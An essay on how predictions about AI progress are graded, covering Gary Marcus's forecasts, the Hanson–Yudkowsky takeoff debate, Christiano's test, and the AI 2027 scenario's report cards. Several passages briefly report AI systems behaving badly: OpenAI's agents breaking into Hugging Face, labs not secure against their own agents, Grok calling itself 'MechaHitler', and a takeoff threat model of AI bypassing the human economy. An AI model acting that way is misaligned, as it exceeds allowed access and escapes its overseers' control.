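Some of the seventeen predictions were fairly definite, such as that AI would replace less than 10 percent of the workforce, and that no single system would solve more than four of the ten challenges in a bet he had just made with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage. Others had no threshold. For example, he predicted separately that unreliability, hallucinations and reasoning errors would "continue to haunt" generative AI. A few embarrassing mistakes would satisfy all three predictions, and because much the same weakness causes all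 three problems, the predictions are closer to one success than to three.

A reader rewrote Marcus's list of predictions in the voice of an enthusiast, which showed how little some of its wording committed him to. "No more than four" of the challenges became "up to 4", and no AGI in 2025 became AGI "as soon as 2026". The same events would have made both versions true.

Marcus also changed his test for GPT-5. He predicted, with low confidence, that there might still be no "GPT-5 level" model, which he defined as "a huge, across the board quantum leap forward as judged by community consensus". This test is better than the 2024 version because a company can't pass it by picking a name, and because he specified who would judge. But Marcus and Habryka had just shown how hard it was to find a consensus on reasoning models. When GPT-5 came out, Marcus called it underwhelming.

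His list for 2026 is shorter. The year is not quite over, and nobody appears to have published a full review of the list. *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of forecasts by many people, records his prediction that humanoid home robots would be "all demo and very little product". A grader could roughly check this by counting the robots sold to households. He also predicted that there would be no AGI in 2026 or 2027 and doubted that many people would publicly disagree, though Brockman and Huang had done so by September.

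Marcus also predicted that people would come to know 2025 as the year of the "peak bubble". He added, "Valuations may go up before they fall," so no rise in 2026 counts against his prediction.

A bet on much the same question shows the alternative. Remmelt and Marcus, in *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, staked $5,000 against $25,000 on a crash by the end of 2026 (this Marcus is not Gary Marcus). They agreed that a crash meant at least two of the following:

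- OpenAI's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $1.6 billion.
- Anthropic's revenue for either year is below $400 million.
- Nvidia's data center revenue falls below $8.5 billion in any quarter.

Remmelt, who bet on the crash, has very nearly lost. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were together earning revenue at a rate of $100 billion a year by July 2026. The bet's criteria are clear, but they don't mention valuations. If investors halved the value of AI companies while sales kept growing, many people would call it a crash, and Remmelt would still owe the money.

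In the last item on his 2026 list, Marcus predicted that the other items would be less accurate than the previous year's, because the field had become more open to new ideas and therefore harder to predict. The admission is gracious, but it also gives him one more correct prediction if the others do badly.

Marcus has so far been the main judge of his own lists, and finding another judge is hard. Manifold's *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications*, a small prediction market on a longer-range list, calls his grades for 2024 "somewhat debatable". Its creator objects to people scoring their own predictions, but is reluctant to let a language model decide because some of the predictions are about whether language models make mistakes. The creator also distrusts polls, because traders want their own side to win, and so settled on "general consensus" of some sort and promised not to bet.

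A yearly list also leaves out what the forecaster says during the rest of the year. According to Todd, former Google head Eric Schmidt was one of the few people to foresee how quickly AI would advance in mathematics, and Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy". By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems and, it seems, one of the Millennium Prize problems, famous mathematical questions that each carry a million-dollar reward.

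Marcus grades other people more strictly than himself. In April 2024 Elon Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025, and in August 2026 he predicted that it would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus (2026) says in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* that Musk essentially just pushed back the date. Musk had certainly missed the first prediction by Marcus's standards, but the second also leaves out physical work and requires AI to surpass people at every digital task, which is clearer than being "smarter". Marcus offered to bet a million dollars against each prediction, and Musk did not respond to either offer.

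### What Hanson and Yudkowsky disputed

The longest-running argument about the pace of AI is over *takeoff*, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who then hoped to build a self-improving AI, began debating it on a blog they shared. They debated it live in 2011 and were still writing about it in 2013. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 forum post, searched the resulting 700 pages for checkable predictions.

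Yudkowsky and Hanson both thought that machine intelligence would probably arrive this century and make the economy grow far faster. Yudkowsky expected a single AI to improve its own design and become much smarter than anything else in the world within weeks or hours, rather than years. People called this scenario "FOOM" and described it as "a brain in a box in a basement". Hanson expected AI systems, their owners and the surrounding economy to improve together, trading tools and knowledge as companies do, so that no project would get far ahead of the rest.

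The main disagreement was about whether growth would be *local*, though people usually remember it as being about speed. Hanson's takeoff is also fast by the standards of any economy in history. Someone who says today that "fast takeoff" looks more likely could mean that AI is improving quickly, that one company is pulling away from the others, or both.

### Deep learning as evidence for each side

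Around 2012, a few years after the debate began, researchers started getting striking results from deep learning, which trains large neural networks on large amounts of data. Supporters of both men have claimed these results as confirmation.

The best evidence for Yudkowsky is the failure of hand-built knowledge. Hanson admired Cyc, a project that had paid people for decades to enter facts into a database one at a time, and he thought other AI projects would want to import that database. Yudkowsky replied that Cyc contained no knowledge of the real world, only neatly arranged words. Modern language models acquired their knowledge without using Cyc and can do far more with that knowledge than Cyc can with its database.

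Yudkowsky pointed to AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that reached a superhuman level at Go in days by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. Hanson had said that an AI would find it hard to do without civilization's accumulated knowledge, but this program used none of the Go knowledge people had built up over centuries and played better as a result. Hanson answered that this was very weak evidence, because he had always allowed that a narrow tool could improve quickly.

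Hanson's supporters emphasize computing power. Yudkowsky had argued that better algorithms mattered far more than hardware, and estimated that a mind as smart as a person's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps 1996. Hanson thought AI succeeded when hardware became cheap enough to apply old methods more vigorously. AlexNet, the image-recognition program that set off the boom in 2012, fits that description well. Its main techniques already existed, but its creators used graphics chips to train a much bigger network. For the rest of the decade, developers doubled the computing power of their training runs about every six months.

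Hanson also expected AI designs to converge on a standard, as cars and computers had, which would make them easier to share. Yudkowsky saw so many incompatible designs in 2008 that he doubted one AI could use what another had learned. Most leading systems now use transformers, and developers routinely take a network trained for one purpose and adapt it to another. They can also average the parameters of two related image models to get a working blend.

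Other people think deep learning contradicted both men. One forum commenter called it "mostly orthogonal" to the line between their positions, since Yudkowsky had expected deep insights and little hardware, while Hanson had favored hand-coded knowledge and systems of many specialized parts. Deep learning instead combined a few fairly simple designs with enormous amounts of hardware and text. Still, people with similar knowledge of the debate have reached opposite verdicts. One defender of Yudkowsky was amazed that anyone could think a decade of deep learning had strongly vindicated Hanson.

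Even the role of computing power is unsettled. A critic of the 2023 post guessed that if today's chips had been sent back to 2008 without any instructions, researchers would still have needed many years to invent something like GPT-3. Given the instructions but not the chips, the critic argued, they could have assembled enough hardware to run a small language model within a year. On this view, ideas were the bottleneck, as Yudkowsky had said. The post's author replied by asking for any important system that had worked without a lot of computing power. That is a good reply about what did happen, but the critic's claim was about what could have happened, which nobody can test. Liberals and conservatives had the same problem when they argued about why the Soviet Union had reformed.

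### Which of their statements were definite enough

The 2023 post judged each prediction by asking which man's followers would have been more surprised by the next 15 years. This amounts to estimating a likelihood ratio without numbers. The table lists the main questions and whether the debaters' wording lets a grader answer them.

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Can a grader decide? |
|---|---|---|---|
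| Is Cyc a promising approach? | No | Yes | Yes, for Yudkowsky, though Cyc still has customers |
| Which comes first, AI or a computer copy of a human brain? | AI | The copy, by a slight margin | Nearly, for Yudkowsky |
| Can AI systems easily share what they have learned? | No | Yes | Yes, for Hanson |
| Do one project's improvements help others? | Seldom | Yes | Yes, for Hanson |
| Do algorithms matter more than computing power? | Yes | No | Partly, leaning toward Hanson |
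| Does AI need humanity's accumulated knowledge? | Not with the right design | Yes | No |
| How many insights are missing? | About ten, or perhaps one or two | Many, mostly small | No |

The first four questions split evenly. The second counts for little, because both men said they were very uncertain and Hanson leaned only slightly toward copies of brains. The post gives Hanson a small overall lead, mainly because its author considers computing power more important than Cyc. A reader who put a lot of weight on Cyc could call it a draw.

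The question about computing power is only partly decidable because Yudkowsky's desktop estimate was about what is possible in principle. The fact that nobody has built a human-level mind on a 1996 desktop doesn't refute it. In a later discussion, he accepted that recent results had come from spending huge amounts on computing power, but attributed this to researchers' cognitive limitations. This is the kind of side assumption that Duhem described, which may be true but prevents anything real researchers do from refuting the original claim.

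The last two questions can't be graded because their terms are too loose. AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, while language models are trained on a large share of everything people have written, so the answer to the first question depends on which system the grader considers more typical of future AI. The second question is about insights, and neither man said how to count them. A grader who counts the transformer as one big idea will side with Yudkowsky, while one who counts the hundreds of small refinements in each new model will side with Hanson.

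Yudkowsky has also claimed credit for a prediction that is hard to find. In a later discussion, he said he had argued against Hanson that people can design cars without having a "Car Design Cortex". He added that GPT-3, with its simple design and broad abilities, had proved him more right than he expected. The 2023 post reports that searching the debate for "car", "automobile" and "cortex" did not turn up the argument. Yudkowsky had said that a human-level AI would be able to work in many fields, but he had not clearly said that its design would be simple. He may have made the argument somewhere else, or remembered a fairly general claim as a more specific one, as the Israeli students did with their probabilities.

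None of these questions is about FOOM itself. Neither man gave a date for takeoff, and each could lose every row of the table and still be right about how takeoff will go. A reviewer of the post, much like Popper, compared the skill of writing sentences that later look like correct predictions to astrology. He suspected that if people are still seriously arguing about how a prediction turned out, it may never have been a forecast. That seems too harsh for the first four questions, on which most readers of the debate now agree, but fair for the last two.

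### Christiano's test

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a definition of slow takeoff that avoids most of these problems. He calls takeoff slow if world economic output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, and fast if the one-year doubling comes first.

Even a "slow" takeoff would be much faster than current growth. World output now grows by about 3 percent a year, which doubles it in a little over 23 years. To double in four years, it would have to grow by about 19 percent a year. If growth in four successive years is 10, 16, 22 and 30 percent, output doubles over those four years, and if it later doubles in a single year, the takeoff was slow. If growth is instead 3, 3, 4 and 5 percent and then 110 percent, the takeoff was fast, because output rose by only 16 percent in the four years before it doubled in one.

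The test has an event, a measure and a threshold. It needs no date because it depends only on which of two things happens first, so people who expect AGI in 2028 and people who expect it in 2060 can both use it. It can give odd results near the boundary. If output grows by 3, 5, 15 and 65 percent in successive years, it doubles over the four years. If it then grows by 110 percent in the fifth, the takeoff counts as slow, even though nearly all the growth came in the last two years. The two periods could also overlap, so a careful bettor would want to know whether the four years must end before the single year begins.

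A larger problem is that not everyone in the debate cares about output. The test doesn't distinguish growth caused by one company from growth caused by thousands, which was the main point of dispute between Hanson and Yudkowsky. The test also works only if output reflects what AI can do. In an exchange with Christiano in September 2021, Yudkowsky argued that it might not. A self-driving car that copes with 99 percent of road situations is worth almost nothing, he said, unless somebody builds a city where only such cars drive, and regulations prevent that. He expected AI to have little effect on world output until it could bypass the human economy. In that case the test should eventually return "fast", but it would give no warning, and people might not survive to see the result.

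Events up to late 2026 are consistent with this worry but don't settle it. Todd finds that AI's abilities had outrun most forecasts made since early 2025, while GDP and employment still showed no large effects. Marcus, who thinks progress is oversold, wrote in September that the world economy had "scarcely budged". People can therefore cite accurate facts for either side, using AI's mathematical abilities to argue that progress is fast or economic output to argue that it is slow. By Christiano's test, the takeoff so far has been neither fast nor slow, because output has not doubled over any period that counts. AI 2027 is a scenario with many dated numbers, so Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write it, could measure progress against it before the scenario ended. Their *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that progress was running at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace,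 and a July update put it at 75 percent.

Christiano likewise repeatedly asked Yudkowsky for a prediction that would separate their views before takeoff. They could not agree on an example from the past either. Yudkowsky thought that anyone with Christiano's views should have been surprised when AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. Christiano replied that Go programs had been improving by about one stone (a unit of handicap) a year for decades. At first he estimated that AlphaGo's successors were five or six years ahead of that trend, and attributed much of that lead to greater investment. After recalculating during the exchange, he raised the estimate to about ten years and agreed that this was a lot more.

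Yudkowsky was suspicious of the unit because, he said, somebody looking back could try different measures until one made the jump look predictable. Christiano answered that the graph dated from 2014, before AlphaGo existed. This addressed the objection by showing that nobody had picked the measure to fit the outcome. They still disagreed about what a jump of ten years in a board game implies for other technologies. Christiano thought that important technologies improve gradually because many people invest in them, as with aircraft and computer chips. Yudkowsky thought that people who like smooth graphs can always find an industry that has one. He cited the Wright brothers' first airplane as a sudden breakthrough, while Christiano thought it had to become much better before it mattered.

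### Facts, meaning and weight

Marcus's critics and the takeoff debaters were arguing about several things at once, and each calls for a different remedy.

| Disagreement over | In Marcus's lists | In the takeoff debate | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | How many company trials of AI led to lasting use | Whether AI systems can share what they learn | Waiting, and counting |
| Meaning | Whether the brackets define "massive advance" | Whether "fast" refers to ability, output or one project's lead | Choosing a reading before the outcome |
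| Weight | Many small successes or one big failure | Cyc or computing power | Saying in advance which predictions matter |

Disagreements over how much each prediction should count are the easiest to overlook, because people can have them even when they agree on every grade. In *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong*, davegoldblatt used language models to extract 2,218 testable claims from 474 of Marcus's posts and score them as of March 2, 2026. The analysis found that Marcus was more right than wrong, and that he did best when he pointed to a specific technical fault.

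In a Hacker News discussion that frontpage reproduces, readers drew different conclusions from the grading of Marcus's claims. Some thought it vindicated him. Others said that he was famous for predicting that the whole AI business would crash, which had not happened, and that being right about unreliable chatbots hardly made up for that. One asked whether Marcus had ever said *when* the crash would come. Another suggested scoring chains of claims together, so that a true claim would count for less when its author had used it to support a false one. Several distrusted the grades because language models had assigned them and no person had checked them, a weakness that davegoldblatt acknowledged.

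Likelihood ratios are one way to weight the predictions. If Marcus and his critics both gave a 95 percent chance that models would still hallucinate in 2025, his being right favors neither side. If he gave a crash by 2026 an 80 percent chance and they gave it 20, the outcome would shift the odds between them by a factor of four. Most of the 2,218 claims concern things that both sides expected, so they would carry little weight. But Marcus never gave a probability or a firm date for the crash, so nobody can grade the prediction that would best distinguish his view from his critics' view.

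Gary Marcus's best-known claim about the pace of progress is that the gains from simply making language models bigger would eventually start to run out. He says that he predicted this in 2022 and that comments from industry insiders in late 2024 confirmed it. *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*, a forum post, agrees that scaling will run out at some point but argues that it "clearly hasn't yet", since reasoning models are still language models with a lot of extra training. Marcus counts only pretraining as scaling, while his critic counts every way of putting more computing power into a model. The word "eventually" also leaves Marcus's prediction without a date by which it could be judged wrong.

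## What graded records of AI forecasts show

Nobody can grade a prediction that something will happen "eventually", but some forecasters have published dates and numbers and later checked them. People who studied older predictions about AI had less to grade. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analyzed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, reducing each to a single date. Both experts and non-experts most often predicted it would arrive in 15 to 25 years. The experts contradicted one another, and their predictions were much like those that had already failed. For dates still in the future, though, Armstrong and Sotala could measure only how far people disagreed.

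Muehlhauser's 2016 review found that people often exaggerate how extravagant early AI forecasts were. Context helped him understand what a forecaster had expected, but if a forecast had no deadline, he couldn't infer one from context.

### Hits, misses and half credit

The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, has ended each edition since 2018 with up to ten predictions for the next twelve months. The following edition marks each one a hit, a partial or a miss and gives a reason. By 2026 the team had graded 69 predictions, with 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses. The success rate is 48 percent if only hits count, or 57 percent if each partial counts as half a hit.

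The team grades a prediction as partial if it got the direction right but failed a specific condition. For example, the predicted trend may have occurred at a different company, or a number may have approached the threshold without crossing it. Forecasters set thresholds to avoid arguments about near misses, and grading near misses as partials makes those arguments possible again. The last column below shows what the results would be if partials earned a full point, which the team never gives them.

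| Predictions made in | Hits | Partials | Misses | Hits only | Half credit | Full credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 to 2024 | 31 | 8 | 20 | 53% | 59% | 66% |
| 2025 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 20% | 45% | 70% |
| All years | 33 | 13 | 23 | 48% | 57% | 67% |

The 2025 predictions did far worse than the earlier ones if only hits count, but slightly better if partly correct predictions get full credit. The report's writers grade their own predictions, and they advise readers to be suspicious of partial grades. They publish the reason for every grade, so readers can take away the half point from any prediction they think doesn't deserve it.

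Many of the missed predictions were premature. In 2018 the State of AI team predicted that access to chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. They marked this a miss in 2019, though by 2022 chips were at the center of export controls. A 2023 prediction that somebody would spend more than $1 billion training a single model also came true only after its deadline. The team left both graded as misses, whereas Herbert Simon treated the late arrival of the computer chess champion he had predicted as a small error.

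The 48 percent result is hard to judge. The team points out that most of its predictions concern unlikely events, such as a particular acquisition collapsing, and that anyone could score well by predicting that nothing unusual will happen. The team also published no probabilities, so readers can't judge its calibration.

### How fast is 65 percent?

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that automates its own research and builds superintelligence by the end of 2027. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded what they and their coauthors had written about 2025. They gave each numerical prediction a pace. A pace of 1 means that events are moving as fast as the scenario predicted, and 0.5 means half as fast. Roughly speaking, if the story has something happen after six months and it takes nine, the pace is 0.67.

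They sorted 15 such predictions into categories. Averaging the categories gave a pace between 58 and 66 percent, which they summarized as about 65. The 15 individual predictions had a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84.

The results differ because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which grew mostly on schedule. If all seven had a pace of 1, and the other eight, spread over four categories, had a pace of 0.5, the average prediction would have a pace of 0.73. The average category would have a pace of 0.6, because computing power would be only one of five categories.

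Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred categories because they can directly track what AI can do, which makes the amount of computing power less informative. Their reason is sensible, and the choice gave them the lower grade, so they can't have made it to flatter themselves. But the scenario didn't specify weights, and someone who considered computing power the main driver of progress could defend 84 percent.

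The choice between 65 and 84 percent changes the forecast dates for the takeoff. In the scenario, the takeoff runs through 2027, beginning 21 months after publication and ending after 33. At 65 percent of the scenario's pace, those periods become about 32 and 51 months, so the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 84 percent, it would run from about May 2027 to July 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, and after adjusting for that they moved their own range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

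| Measure | In the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's yearly rate of revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |
| Length of programming tasks that AI can do | Two different curves | 1.04 or 0.66 times the pace |
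| Speedup of AI research from using AI | A steady rise from early 2025 | Well behind |
| Computing power | Rapid growth | Mostly on pace, but the largest training run is uncertain |

Results on the software test fell most clearly short of the scenario. In the scenario, the best score rose 13 points within a few months, from 72 to 85 percent. The actual gain was 2.5 points. Revenue was slightly higher than predicted.

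Task length has two figures because of an error in a graph. METR measures the length of programming tasks by how long they take a skilled person, and estimates the longest tasks a model can complete with an 80 percent success rate. In April 2025 the scenario's forecasters published a curve showing how this length would grow if AI progressed at the speed of *AI 2027*, but an error made the curve rise too fast. Actual progress was 0.66 times the pace of the published curve and 1.04 times the pace of a central curve from the model that the graph was supposed to represent.

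A critic can reasonably judge forecasters by the graph they showed people, and the forecasters can reasonably reply that their model was right but they drew the graph incorrectly. Lifland and Kokotajlo reported both figures, so readers can see what the disagreement is about. They added that using their newer model in April 2025 would have given a result between the two.

### A starting point that moved

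The lowest grade went to *uplift*, the factor by which AI tools speed up the work of AI companies. In the story, AI takes off because it accelerates its own development, so uplift matters a great deal. A reviewer on the blog Second Thoughts argued that uplift was the most important part of the forecast and that, by the forecasters' own estimate, it was only 17 percent of what they had predicted.

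Kokotajlo replied that the figure was so low mainly because he and his coauthors had revised their estimate of the starting point. When they wrote the scenario, they had overestimated how much AI was already speeding up research. METR later ran a randomized trial in which experienced open-source developers took longer on their tasks when they could use early-2025 AI tools.

In a hypothetical example, suppose the scenario assumed that AI made research 1.3 times as fast in April 2025 and predicted 1.5 times as fast by December, but the true figures were 1.1 and 1.3. The true figure rose by 0.2, as predicted. But a grader who still used the scenario's April figure would compare 1.3 with the true December figure, also 1.3, and conclude that nothing had changed.

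Both ways of grading are reasonable. Grading from the original starting point measures how far the world is behind the story, and grading from the revised one measures how fast it is moving. Even the forecasters had trouble describing the result. In the same discussion, Lifland wrote that progress had been 17 percent *slower* than predicted, which would make the pace 83 percent of the predicted pace instead of 17 percent. The reviewer corrected the post after hearing from the forecasters.

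Nobody can observe uplift directly, either, and Lifland called the figure an educated guess. In a survey of Anthropic's technical staff, the median estimate was that AI made them twice as fast at coding. Such estimates can be wrong, since developers in METR's trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

### Sentences that pass at any speed

Lifland and Kokotajlo judged most of the scenario's descriptive statements to be on pace, even though they estimated that its quantitative measures were advancing at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. Loose wording probably accounts for some of the difference. The scenario said that coding and research agents were "beginning to transform their professions" in mid-2025, which they graded "fairly accurate". That description would fit professions changing at the predicted speed or at two thirds of it, so its accuracy does little to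 show which speed is right.

Two statements with more specific details did worse, though two cases are too few to prove a pattern. In the scenario, OpenBrain was three to nine months ahead of its rivals, while Lifland and Kokotajlo put the real lead at zero to two months. Coding agents in the scenario also took instructions through the office chat programs Slack and Teams. Lifland and Kokotajlo doubted that people used agents that way especially often, but considered the spirit of the prediction correct because agents were working more independently.

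They also gave themselves less credit for easy successes. They noted that the scenario's account of how companies train models on a written list of rules was already true before publication. They were unsure about a statement that models no longer caused incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024. In July 2025 Elon Musk's chatbot Grok had called itself "MechaHitler", but a footnote in the scenario excluded incidents that users had encouraged, and users had partly encouraged this one.

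Readers of the AI Futures Project's blog, where the grading appeared, challenged several verdicts:

- The scenario said that companies would update their models "frequently". One reader had imagined daily or weekly retraining on the news and gave the prediction a B or B minus. Kokotajlo answered that the scenario puts that kind of learning in early 2027.
- The same reader asked how anybody could grade the size of a lead without naming the company that held it.
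- Another pointed out that, according to the project's own graph, the fictional model Agent-1 could do tasks lasting between a week and a month. No real model could, so the reader asked why statements about Agent-1 counted as mostly correct.

The last objection is the strongest. A claim like "Agent-1 is a good hacker" can mean that some model will be good at hacking by late 2025, or that a model with Agent-1's other abilities will exist and also be good at hacking. The prediction did well on the first reading but was early at best on the second.

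### Other graders, other grades

Outsiders were sometimes more generous than the forecasters. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) found the predictions for mid-2025 "substantially vindicated" and about one month behind. It considered every prediction for August "essentially realized" by the end of September, but scores on the software test still hadn't reached 85 percent at the end of the year. A one-month delay is also larger than it sounds, because the scenario was only five months old at the end of August. Taking six months to cover five is a pace of 83 percent.

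FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (April 2026) comes from forecasters who had contributed to AI 2027's original timeline forecast and expected slower progress than the other contributors. It acknowledges that a story is hard to evaluate because nobody can count how many of its details were right. Some of the parallels it draws between the scenario and real events are close. In the scenario, a model becomes a good hacker as a side effect of learning to code and browse the web. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of serious software flaws, the company's security researchers likewise attributed the ability to general improvements in coding and reasoning.

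Other parallels depend more on interpretation. In the scenario, the Pentagon hires the leading AI company, and "AI safety sympathizers" later lose their influence inside it. In reality, the Pentagon signed a contract with Anthropic in July 2025 and then, after a dispute over the company's limits on military use, labeled it a supply chain risk. FutureSearch treats this as the same political logic applied to an entire company. But a reader could just as well call the prediction wrong, because the government fell out with a leading AI company instead of drawing closer to it.

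FutureSearch moved its date for superhuman coders from 2032 to 2031, so it treated the parallels as evidence. But it also said that the obstacles it had predicted, including friction with the government, "all seem very real". Events that year had confirmed parts of both the fast scenario and the case for a slower one.

*AI 2027 Tracker*, which follows 53 predictions from the AI 2027 scenario, reports that the risks have been arriving before the capabilities. Its creator asks readers to point out predictions he has misinterpreted and grades that are too generous or too harsh. The request is wise because anyone who turns a story into 53 separate claims has to choose how to interpret each one.

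### The second official grade

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) graded the scenario again in August in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and estimated that events were moving at 70 to 90 percent of the predicted pace. Some of the improvement was real. AI companies' valuations had been moving at 44 percent of the predicted speed at the first grading, but Lifland said in the Second Thoughts discussion that they had since roughly caught up.

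The second grading also used a different method. It dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the computing predictions for late 2025, and it split uplift into separate figures for public and internal models. The omissions removed a bad result on benchmarks and probably some good ones on computing. Nobody can tell how much of the rise from 65 percent came from faster progress unless someone also grades the new data with the old method.

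The section on early 2026, "Coding Automation", had held up well. The next section, "China Wakes Up", had not, because there was no sign that the Chinese government had merged the country's AI projects. In the scenario, OpenBrain's security was also good enough to stop criminal gangs and disgruntled employees. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* concludes that the real companies fall short because they are not secure against their own AI agents, but suggests that they may look better if only the theft of models is considered, which would be a narrower reading chosen after the outcome.

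The biggest numerical error was about how much the public cares about AI. The poll that the forecasters had picked showed no increase, and they wondered whether they should have picked a better measure, because AI seemed much more prominent to them than a year before. A reader objected that the prediction was wrong in spirit too. The reader said that the public had mostly ignored or dismissed the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and that people who work on AI meet unusually many people who are excited or worried about it. One of the forecasters agreed that somebody with no other information should trust the poll over the forecasters' impressions.

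The same forecaster also raised the possibility of leaving the poll out when estimating the pace of AI, because AI does not improve faster when the public notices it. This is a good argument, but it would have been more convincing before the poll results were known. Excluding the poll would have raised the estimated pace.

People who agree on a grade can still disagree about the future. The three forecasters published separate dates for the arrival of an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI to code. Kokotajlo's median was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030.

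The forecasters' dates also moved later during 2025 and then earlier again. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) explained the move to earlier dates. METR had revised its test, and newer models did well on it. Kokotajlo had also lowered his estimate of the task length an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because a new model had impressed him. These shifts meant that a skeptic could cite the later dates in January 2026 as proof that the scenario had failed, while a believer could cite the earlier dates by August.

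### Grades given before the deadline

Some forecasters grade their predictions before the deadline. In January 2026 the blog Planned Obsolescence published predictions for the year, and by early March its forecast of how long a programming task AI could handle already looked too low. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) revisits ten predictions without numbers. One was that AI would not be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal. After AI proved dozens of specialized theorems that summer, the forecaster first decided that the prediction had clearly failed, but then found the question "more ambiguous" than expected. For instance, a grader has to decide how much of the paper a person may write.

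A prediction that something will happen by a certain date can't be proven wrong until that date passes, whereas a prediction that it won't happen can be proven wrong earlier. *How did Leopold do?* (2026) overlooked this when grading a 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who expected AGI by about 2027. It called revenue his clearest miss because he had predicted a rate of $100 billion a year by mid-2026 and the best figure so far was $60 billion. A reader replied that being off by less than a factor of two wasn't bad, especially since it was not yet April, and the grader softened the wording.

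By July, according to Todd, OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached $100 billion. If Aschenbrenner's figure covers both companies, what looked like his clearest miss came true almost on time. If it means a single company, the prediction was still a miss, because neither had reached that figure alone. *Situational Awareness* (2026), a scorecard named after the essay, is more careful because it lists what would lead the grader to change a grade. A reader of *How did Leopold do?* built another scorecard, which counts three predictions on track, one wrong and two still open. It marks Aschenbrenner wrong for predicting that open-source models would decline, since the leading Chinese ones were only about three to six months behind the best models.

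### What 421 forecasters expected of 2025

At the start of 2025, the newsletter AI Digest asked 421 people to predict where AI would stand at the end of the year. Epoch AI analyzed the answers with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. The forecasters were not representative of any wider group. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three quarters saw more than a 10 percent chance that this would end extremely badly.

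| Question | At the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly rate of revenue at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
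| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

Two of the benchmark forecasts were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. Some forecasters underestimated the Cybench score because they thought companies would be reluctant to publish results that made their models look dangerous.

The revenue forecasts had the largest error. The survey's starting figure was outdated because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The three companies' revenue was probably closer to $6.4 billion by the end of that year. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, which would have taken the corrected figure to $19.2 billion at most. Epoch AI therefore concludes that the outdated figure explains only part of the error. Revenue grew almost fivefold, which the respondents had not expected even though, as a group, they thought the world would change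 within a few years.

Like the scenario's forecasters, they overestimated public concern. Epoch AI remarks that this seems to fit the standard complaint that technologists overrate how much their technology matters to everyone else.

Forecasters could also give a range that they thought had an 80 percent chance of containing the result. About 87 percent of the ranges for the software test contained the result, compared with 70 percent for Cybench and 58 percent for revenue. Well-calibrated forecasters would average about 80 percent over many questions. But all the forecasters faced the same result on each question, so these figures amount to a handful of tests of the group, not hundreds.

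The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise the official risk level of its models in four areas. Respondents thought it would probably do so for cybersecurity and for models acting on their own, and it did. They gave only a 30 percent chance to a "high" rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, but OpenAI gave that rating as well. OpenAI removed the fourth area, persuasion, from its list in April, so that question could not be resolved.

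A company's own rating is easy to look up, but it may not settle the disagreement. A reader who criticized the grading of *AI 2027* noted that Anthropic had tightened its safeguards because it "could not rule out" a danger, and that OpenAI had at first said only that it expected future models to reach the high level. Someone who thinks chatbots are little help to a would-be terrorist can accept the higher rating and attribute it to caution. Epoch AI thinks that GPT-5.2 did meet OpenAI's standard by the end of the year.

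People who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted faster progress on FrontierMath than people who expected them later. But over a year of well-defined questions on all five benchmarks, the two groups were about equally accurate. The group expecting human-level machines later did slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

### When a benchmark loses its value

Both the scenario and the survey predicted higher scores on SWE-bench Verified than models achieved. The test consists of 500 problems from real software projects written in Python. A model proposes a fix for each problem, and the project's automatic tests check it. The score is a good resolution criterion because people who disagree about AI can still agree that 80.9 percent is below 88, but it is harder to decide what the score means.

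In February 2026 OpenAI said that the benchmark was no longer a good measure of the best models, because some had seen the solutions in training, which makes scores too high, and some faulty tests rejected good solutions, which makes scores too low. METR also found that maintainers would reject about half of the fixes that pass the tests, according to a chatbot's summary that a reader posted on the AI Futures Project's blog.

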